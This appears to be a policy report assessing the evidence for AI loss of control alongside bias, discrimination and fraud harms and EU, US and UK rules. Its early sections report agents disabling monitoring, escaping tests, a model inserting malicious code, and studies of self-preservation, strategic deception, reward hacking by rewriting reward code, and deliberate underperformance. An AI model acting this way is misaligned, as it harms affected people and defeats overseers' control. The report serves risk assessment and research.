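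If poor isolation was the main cause, escapes should become rare as companies seal their test environments. OpenAI says it has isolated its test environments further, restricted internet access and added monitoring. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody could patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do". In early October OpenAI reported that some of its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The company was using those agents internally, not testing them, so a better-sealed test environment would not have stopped them.

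## How strong the evidence for loss of control is

People did not permanently lose control of an AI system in any of the known incidents of 2026. The case for expecting a loss that severe rests on a theoretical argument and on experiments that test parts of it.

### The theoretical argument

Uuk and colleagues summarise several versions of the argument. The boldest is by Dung (2025), who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The versions differ in detail, but most of them need four premises:

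1. Companies will build highly capable systems that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Such goals will usually give a system a reason to resist correction.
4. Some of these systems will be able to resist successfully.

The first premise is already partly true, since companies sell AI agents and compete to make them work for longer without help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of time agents could work autonomously had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The main objection is that progress may stop short of the abilities on which the argument depends, and some experts think AI will never have them. Companies could also build other kinds of AI. Some researchers are trying to develop systems that predict without pursuing goals, but these would have to compete with agents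 that do the whole job.

Unintended goals can arise because training rewards what developers can measure, which is not always what they want. In one experiment in the Safety Report, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Critics object that unwanted behaviour is not the same as a goal. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, and warn against reading human-like strategy into what models do. A model that misbehaves in one test but not in a slightly different one may have no stable goal.

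The third premise is known as instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and has more resources. If the retailer's agent in the invented case aims to keep the shelves full, a stop command is an obstacle, even though nobody trained the agent to value its own survival. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this, in which the best strategy for an agent under most reward functions is to seek power by keeping its options open. But the theorem concerns agents that act optimally, and "most" is measured across all possible reward functions. Developers train imperfect agents on rewards they have chosen, and may manage to train a system that accepts correction. An agent that has nearly finished a small task also gains little by resisting. The premise is more convincing as a tendency that developers have to counteract than as a law.

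Even a system with a reason to resist might fail, because it would have to conceal its actions, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut it down, all at once and in the real world. Some experts expect monitoring to catch such behaviour before it succeeds. Uuk and colleagues reply that whether safeguards are sufficient depends on the system's capability, so the success of safeguards with today's models is weak evidence that they would work on much stronger ones.

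The argument needs all four premises, so moderate disagreements about each one compound. Suppose two people estimate the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. If one person gives every premise 80%, the combined probability is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the other gives every premise 30%, it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. These results differ by a factor of about fifty, even though neither person holds an extreme view on any premise.

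### How Uuk and colleagues graded the experiments

Nobody can test the whole argument, but researchers can test whether models have the abilities and tendencies it relies on. Uuk and colleagues searched for such studies until August 2025, selected 19, and assessed what they show about eight properties. Four studies bear on more than one property, so there are 25 assessments.

For each assessment, three of the authors independently scored three kinds of validity. In a study of persuasion, for example, they would consider:

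- construct validity, or whether the test measures persuasion and not something else, such as good writing
- content validity, or whether it covers the important forms of persuasion and not just a short debate
- external validity, or whether the result would hold outside the experiment

The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. Fixed rules then turned the three scores into a grade for the study:

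- A single "insufficient" makes the study speculative, whatever its other scores.
- Two or three "reasonable" scores make the property highly plausible if the study supports it, or highly implausible if the study contradicts it.
- Any other combination makes the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

A second set of rules combines the studies of each property into a verdict. A "highly" verdict requires at least one study with that grade, and any study pointing the other way must be speculative. A "weakly" verdict takes the direction that most of the evidence supports. If the evidence is evenly split, or every study is speculative, the verdict is "speculative".

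The verdict on autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps the copies running, is "speculative" because the evidence is evenly split between two studies. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that AI systems could replicate themselves. Black and colleagues (2025) tested many of the separate tasks that replication would involve and concluded that models fell short. Both studies scored "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the rest, so the first counts as weakly plausible evidence and the second as weakly implausible evidence.

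But both studies may be right. A model might be able to copy its files to a server that researchers have provided, yet be unable to rent one itself. The Safety Report supports this reading. It describes a model that copied itself in a laboratory, but also finds that models could not reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks. The label "speculative" would also cover a property that nobody had studied competently, although regulators would know much less about it.

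Situational awareness is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. Three of the six studies support the claim that models have this dangerous property, but two of those are weak and the third is speculative. The other three contradict the claim. Two of them are weak, but the third, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), is the strongest evidence in the review because it is the only one of the 25 assessments with two "reasonable" scores.

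The two weak studies in favour rule out a verdict of "highly implausible", so Uuk and colleagues settled on "weakly implausible". Two weak studies on each side could also have meant "speculative" under their written rules, so in effect they used the strongest study to break the tie. They had good reason to trust that study more, because it was designed to deal with the possibility that a model in the studies in favour recognised a test simply because the test was in its training data.

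### The eight verdicts

Uuk and colleagues also estimated how each verdict would change if the raters had been stricter or more generous.

| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter raters | More generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals autonomously) | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
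| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
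| Situational awareness | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Strategic deception is the best-supported of the positive findings because it holds up under strict scoring. But most of the experiments behind it gave the model a goal or steered it heavily. They show that models can deceive when the situation calls for it, but not that training alone makes them deceptive.

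In a study of reward hacking, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the program that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate it.

Other verdicts rest on very little evidence. Only one study covers goal misgeneralisation, and the behaviour it found may have been random. In one of the two studies on self-preservation, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in staged emergencies where only a harmful act would preserve the model's goal. A model might choose that act because it treats the scenario as a puzzle with one solution.

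"Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability that a claim is true, so a regulator would be wrong to read it as "possible but unlikely." A property that most models have could still be graded weakly plausible if researchers had only tested it in artificial settings.

Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight verdicts into a probability of loss of control either, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact. They call loss of control itself "weakly plausible" as a summary of the table.

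### Weaknesses of the review

The review's most obvious weakness is that its evidence is old. It appeared in October 2026 but covers models released up to mid-2025, a year before the models that broke into Hugging Face. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this and present their verdicts as a baseline for monitoring, not as an upper limit on the risk.

The scores are also the authors' own judgements. The three raters agreed unanimously on 60% of the 75 scores, which sounds reasonable until one allows for chance. Nearly 79% of all their ratings were "caution", so raters who assigned scores at random in the same proportions would often have matched. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Any two raters agreed 72.9% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 64.2%:

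κ = (0.729 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.24 is low. Uuk and colleagues point out that kappa understates agreement when one category dominates, and that a measure designed for such cases gives 0.67. This is a fair defence of the raters, but the dominance of "caution" is itself a problem, because a study with two or more "caution" scores and no "insufficient" can only be graded "weakly". The method was therefore always likely to place most properties in the middle. The raters also saw AI-generated comments on the studies' flaws, though AI models assigned no scores.

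Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and the other two raters also list it as an affiliation. They rated no property "highly plausible" and found against one of the properties most often cited as dangerous, even though readers might expect them to exaggerate the evidence. They also published every individual score, so sceptics can redo the grading.

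Their choice of studies is a bigger concern, because they favoured influential work, and striking demonstrations attract more attention than experiments in which nothing happened. They reply that even this tilted evidence earned only weak grades. That answers doubts about the quality of the evidence, but the selection may still have skewed what the evidence appeared to show. If researchers had run and published more experiments that found no self-preservation, the two studies supporting it might not have dominated.

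The omission of passive loss of control also matters, because this kind may come about more easily. According to *Signals in the Noise*, it can begin when an agent proves useful and its operators check its work less carefully. Of the eight properties, this requires only a modest degree of agency.

### Why realistic tests may be out of reach

No study in the review scored "reasonable" for external validity, and studies of the most serious properties may never do so. A fully realistic test of whether a model would spread copies of itself would require the open internet, servers the model could take over and nobody ready to intervene. If the model succeeded, the researchers would have caused the accident they were trying to predict. Uuk and colleagues therefore attribute the lack of realistic evidence partly to the limits of responsible research, and don't take it as a sign that models lack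 the capability.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one task. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do in an attacker's hands. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into outside software, though the *Incident Report* found that no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

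AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By the time it resumed most of its work around the end of September, it had tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions were sensible, but tests with less internet access are less realistic, so sceptics can more easily dismiss the results as artificial.

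A regulator that insists on realistic demonstrations may therefore be asking for something a responsible laboratory cannot supply. But if it stopped asking for evidence, no result could count against the concern. Tests of the separate steps, like those by Black and colleagues, are a better compromise, because regulators have reason to worry less about a model that repeatedly fails at one necessary step.

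### What later tests found

The 10 runs at AISI are unusually informative because the total number of runs is known, which gives a rate of about 8%. But that rate applies only to one hacking task with some safeguards turned off, and it is weak evidence of how often an agent would overstep while doing someone's accounts.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the incident happened by recreating the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

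These findings weaken the common objection that models misbehave in laboratory tests only because they can tell the situation isn't real. The July incident involved real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The verdict on situational awareness is the most outdated of the eight. According to the Safety Report, which uses evidence published before December 2025, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Some of this may still reflect memorization of published tests rather than self-knowledge. The difference hardly matters to a regulator, because the test result is unreliable either way.

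Good results are already harder to interpret because models may recognize that they are being tested. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. But they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

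AISI has also found evidence of reward hacking, with models cheating in its evaluations. It regards its counts as lower bounds because its detection method may miss some attempts. In one case, a setup error had made a task impossible, and the model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

The findings on self-replication and deliberate underperformance were more reassuring, at least until late 2025. AISI's December 2025 report drew on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models could underperform on purpose when testers prompted them to, but there was not yet evidence that they spontaneously tried to underperform or replicate themselves.

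The Safety Report likewise concluded that models had early forms of the relevant abilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control. When models showed such behaviour, they usually failed in basic ways or someone detected it. One reason the report gave was that agents reliably failed at longer tasks. If the length of the tasks they could complete kept doubling every seven months, it more than tripled in the following year, so this reason is probably much weaker now.

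The fourth premise depends on whether people can catch a system that misbehaves. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review, concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked but depended on conditions that were likely to deteriorate. The experts disagreed about whether staged tests of misalignment provide meaningful evidence.

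By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that let monitors catch undesirable behaviour were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. The main objection to the fourth premise is that monitoring would catch a dangerous system in time. Weaker monitoring undercuts that objection, though it doesn't make a model more likely to resist correction.

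### Expert estimates

The Safety Report traces experts' disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

The best-known figures come from a survey that Grace and colleagues conducted in the autumn of 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

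The second question describes only one way the outcome in the first could happen, so its probability cannot be higher. The answer doubled anyway, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording. The survey is good evidence that concern about losing control extends well beyond a few campaigners, but a regulator should not treat 5% or 10% as a measured risk. The survey also predates every model and incident of 2026.

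## The record of bias, discrimination and fraud, and the state of the rules

Critics of the frontier rules can point to people AI has already harmed, rather than to forecasts. But proof that an employer treated someone unfairly, or that a swindler took someone's savings, doesn't by itself show that AI caused the harm. A prejudiced manager or a patient con man might have done the same thing without it.

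### Bias, discrimination and the four-fifths rule

A system is biased if its errors or decisions differ systematically between groups of people. Discrimination is a narrower, legal term. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its software automatically rejected female applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over. A simple program could apply those age limits without AI.

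Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation using the rule cannot justify it. American lawyers call this disparate impact. It matters especially for AI because a model can learn proxies for protected traits from past decisions, such as the employment gaps in Mobley's complaint.

American regulators have long used a rough test for disparate impact in hiring. They divide one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and treat a result below 0.8 as a warning. Suppose a screening tool passes 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in every group. It would pass 450 of 1,000 applicants from a group in which 500 are qualified, and 240 of 1,000 from a group in which 200 are qualified.

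impact ratio = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

The tool makes errors at the same rates for both groups, so it is unbiased by one common definition, but it fails the four-fifths test badly. Estimates of bias therefore depend on the definition used, as do estimates of loss of control. Whether the employer has broken the law depends on whether the tool measures something the job requires and whether a less harmful alternative exists.

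### Experiments on hiring and lending

Researchers usually test for this bias by giving a model applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's race or sex. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than comparable men, but Black men lower than other comparable candidates. If employers used a cut-off score, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

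For comparison, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points across about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. The two studies measured different outcomes, but they give no reason to assume that AI discriminates more than the recruiters it replaces. The number of people one model can affect is a better reason for concern. A two-point difference across a million applicants would deny 20,000 people a chance.

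Other experiments found larger effects in opposite directions. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and names associated with women in only 11%. But *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates in favour of Black and female candidates after adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of applicants. Instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, failed to prevent these gaps.

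These results are strong evidence that language models respond to race and sex when they should not. They don't show that AI consistently disadvantages the same groups, although any applicant who loses out because of race or sex has a legitimate complaint. They also share a weakness with research on loss of control. The researchers tested models in settings they had built themselves, not commercial screening products used on real applicants, and the models are older than those of 2026.

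Employers often respond that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested that safeguard by having 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. When the AI strongly favoured one racial group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. They were online volunteers with no stake in the outcome, so professional recruiters might be more careful, but a human reviewer is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

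*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) varied the applicant's race and credit score in real mortgage applications. Language models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals, but the hiring results of Karvonen and Marks are a reason not to rely on such instructions.

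In July 2025, Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, a typical proxy for race. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the claim.

### The Workday case in late 2026

Mobley's lawsuit against Workday could eventually provide better evidence, because it concerns a product that thousands of employers use. A judge has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but has let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI learns which applicants are desirable from employers' existing workforces, and so may reproduce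 old biases. Workday disputes this. Some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had read the application.

In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 or over join the age claim. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" for this (Bloomberg Law, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 Judge Lin also allowed nationwide claims under California law, because the alleged misconduct took place at Workday's California headquarters (Miller, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, 2026).

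More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's main arguments:

- For most of those who joined, there is no evidence that Workday's AI ever scored or ranked them.
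- Each employer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because most job applications end in rejection or silence and we would expect similar stories from both groups of employers. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants in each group, but Workday is right that the public record contains no such comparison. Until the plaintiffs produce a measured effect, the case remains a serious allegation rather than evidence of discrimination by AI. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

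It also shows why discrimination is hard to measure. An employer that never records applicants' ages is less tempted to discriminate by age, but nobody can check whether its software discriminates that way.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

There is stronger evidence of actual harm from the Netherlands. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits and pick some for closer checks. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials received the high-risk cases with no explanation of the score.

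The country's data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and unlawful, and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021. The wider scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. Many had to repay entire years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, because of small errors or when they had made none. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

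The software's share of this harm is nevertheless unknown. The model selected people for checks, but officials accused them of fraud, and a harsh reading of the law required them to repay everything. In one group of cases, officials stopped payments to roughly 300 families because they used the same childminding agency, a suspicion officials could form without an algorithm. The scandal establishes that a biased model can contribute to a disaster inside a public office, but it is much weaker evidence of how many parents would have escaped ruin without the model.

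### How much fraud involves AI

AI-enabled fraud uses AI to deceive people for gain, for example by cloning a relative's voice or writing thousands of personalized messages. It differs from fraud about AI, in which a business makes false claims about a product, such as a worthless "AI trading system" that may not use any AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sued several businesses over such claims.

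The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the first in the series to count complaints that involve AI. In 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (about 2%) were "AI related", with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

| Type of crime | AI-related losses in 2025 | All reported losses | AI-related share |
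|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

The label "AI related" means only that the complaint refers to AI. The true share could be higher, because a victim can't tell whether a chatbot wrote an email. The FBI suspects that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. The 1% for business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or a supplier to divert payments, is particularly hard to trust for this reason. The count could also be too high, because it may include fraud about AI and it includes cases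 in which a criminal used AI but would have succeeded without it. 2025 was the first year of counting, so there is no trend to examine.

Other official figures are larger but less specific to AI. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, according to the FTC's statement to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The agency estimates that actual losses in 2024 may have been as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times what people reported that year. If victims under-reported AI-related losses to the same degree, the FBI's $893 million would imply actual losses of about $14 billion. Nobody knows whether they did, and even this figure would include money that criminals could have stolen without AI.

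Interpol found that reported fraud in Europe rose by almost 70% in 2025, and expects AI to be the main cause of further growth over the next three to five years (Irish Examiner's *Interpol*). According to Riehle's summary, Europol concludes in its cybercrime assessment, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), that generative AI already makes scams more convincing, and expects autonomous systems to automate parts of the criminal process. Neither the 70% rise nor Europol's conclusion about scams isolates AI's contribution to fraud. Both agencies' forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as forecasts about loss of control.

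Fraud is certain and very costly, but how much AI adds to it is uncertain. Discrimination is also certain, but AI's contribution is uncertain, and no official series like the FBI's counts AI-related cases. Regulators can still get far more evidence on these harms than on a permanent loss of control, since they can trace payments, compare rejection rates and order companies to keep records.

### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

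The AI Act would produce some of those records by requiring providers of systems for high-risk uses to examine their training data for bias and build the systems to log their operation. An applicant who suspects discrimination could then have evidence to use under the older laws.

The European Commission proposed delaying these duties in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under its plan, the duties would have started once standards and guidance were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Parliament and the member states made these the fixed start dates instead. This gave companies certainty, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready.

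The December 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, while the deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products is August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The lawmakers' stated reason, that technical standards were late, justifies some delay. A duty to examine data for bias is hard to follow or enforce if nobody has settled which measure of bias to use, as the four-fifths example shows. Not all critics of the delay want stricter rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU postponed them instead of fixing them.

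One part of the omnibus may help against discrimination. It widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Testing whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and European data protection law normally restricts such information. Missing age data created the same obstacle in the Workday case.

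The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) mentions that a company adapting someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, so an employer that turns a general chatbot into a screening tool can't leave all the compliance work to the developer.

### Colorado repeals its law before it takes effect

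In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on algorithmic discrimination. It would have required developers of AI systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it but expressed reservations, and lawmakers later delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

Colorado's AI law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to the consultancy Enterprise DNA. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the law.

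The new law drops the duty of care and the requirement that businesses run risk-management programmes, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* explains. It also omits the bias-audit requirements and a provision on diversity that the Justice Department had challenged (Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026)). From 1 January 2027, employers and other businesses must instead tell people when they use such tools. If a tool materially influences a decision against someone, the business has 30 days to describe the tool's role, according to CFO Dive.

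Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and Europe's decision to delay. A bipartisan committee recommended the new approach.

Disclosure could still be useful, because people can't challenge a decision if they don't know software influenced it. The new law also confirms that developers and businesses can be liable under existing anti-discrimination law according to their share of the fault (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*). But a rejected applicant now has to suspect discrimination first, whereas under the old law a business would have had to look for it before anyone complained. Because the 2024 law never applied, there is no evidence on whether its audits would have worked or what they would have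 cost.

### Federal policy on disparate impact

Federal policy changed more fundamentally on 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed an order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The stated reason is that such liability pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid lawsuits, which the order presents as contrary to merit and to the Constitution.

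The EEOC then moved to close its remaining disparate-impact cases by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. In his order against state AI laws the same month, Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes.

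This objection has some force for the screening tool above. To raise the impact ratio to 0.8 without changing the test, the employer would have to apply different pass marks to the two groups, which could itself be direct discrimination. The objection is weaker when a tool relies on a poor proxy, such as the average default rate at someone's college, because removing the proxy may make decisions both fairer and more accurate.

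Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so private plaintiffs can sue despite the order. The age claim is less secure. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and two appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. The claim was still proceeding in November.

The larger loss is in investigation. The EEOC, which supported Mobley's case at an early stage, can demand records from an employer on behalf of people who don't know that software rejected them. Since AI mostly discriminates indirectly, an agency that no longer pursues disparate impact will miss most AI discrimination.

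### State and local rules, and rules against fraud

Some states, by contrast, have tightened their rules. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and California's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated hiring decisions since October 2025. Connecticut's SB 5 took effect in October 2026 and bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

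New York City has the longest experience with compulsory bias audits, and the results are discouraging. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to publish an independent audit each year, with fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found audits from only 18 of 391 employers. The law may not have applied to many of the others, since it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had found one apparent violation among 32 companies, while auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17.

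Anti-fraud law has changed much less, though regulators have added a few specific rules. In 2024, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission confirmed that limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices.

The main difficulty is reaching the criminals, many of whom operate abroad, where the FTC finds investigations difficult and expensive. Civil penalties also do little to deter people already willing to commit crimes. The agency therefore pursues American businesses that help the criminals, such as payment processors and telephone companies. A new statute on AI-enabled fraud would not solve this problem, though more investigators might.

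### Britain narrows its institute's work

When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government promised to examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

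Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the change as protecting citizens from people who would use AI against the country's institutions and values. He also insisted that the institute's work would stay the same, which suggests that bias had not been a large part of it.

The decision removed no legal protection, because the institute is a research body and Britain's Equality Act still applies to decisions made with AI. But it meant the government's best-equipped testers of frontier models would no longer make bias a priority. Their remit still included fraud, which is also a present harm.

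### The dates side by side

| Date | Bias, discrimination and fraud | Safety of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | EU bans on practices such as social scoring apply. Britain's institute gives up its focus on bias. | Britain's institute concentrates on security risks. |
| April 2025 | Trump orders federal agencies away from disparate impact. | |
| August 2025 | | EU duties on general-purpose models apply, including those on systemic risk. |
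| October 2025 | California's regulations on automated hiring decisions apply. | |
| January 2026 | Illinois's rules on AI in employment apply. | California's SB 53 applies. |
| June 2026 | Colorado's 2024 law was due to apply, but the state had repealed it in May. | |
| August 2026 | EU high-risk duties were due to apply, but lawmakers had postponed them. Duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes begin. | The Commission gains powers to enforce the duties on models. |
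| October 2026 | Connecticut bars employers from using AI as a defence. | |
| January 2027 | Colorado's disclosure law takes effect. | New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect. |
| December 2027 | EU duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems. | |
| January 2028 | | Illinois's framework and audit duties take effect. |
| August 2028 | EU duties apply to high-risk AI in products. | |

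The two largest setbacks to AI-specific legislation in the table both concern discrimination, one in the EU and one in Colorado. The EU's duties on models and California's SB 53 started on time. But discrimination and fraud were illegal before any AI-specific legislation, while almost no law dealt specifically with model safety. People therefore have more protection against discrimination and fraud than the left-hand column shows.

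European lawmakers, Colorado lawmakers and the Trump administration all explained their retreats without citing a need to concentrate on loss of control. Only the British government explicitly set bias aside in favour of risks it considered more serious, and its examples were weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

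## What it means for regulation to be proportionate

Someone who calls a rule on loss of control disproportionate could mean any of three things. A lawyer may mean that a court should strike the rule down because it burdens companies more than its aim justifies. A budget official may mean that the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere, such as in a programme against fraud. A scientist may mean that officials describe the danger as better established than it is. These complaints concern legality, allocation and framing, and one can be valid when the others are not. For example, a lawful duty to test models could still be a poor use of inspectors, and officials could still issue a misleading press release about a well-funded programme.

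### The legal test

In EU law, proportionality limits what public authorities may do. *The impact of the European Court of Justice*, by Feshti and Golemi, explains that the Court has recognised the principle since the 1950s. It now appears in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, which confines the EU's institutions to what the treaties' objectives require.

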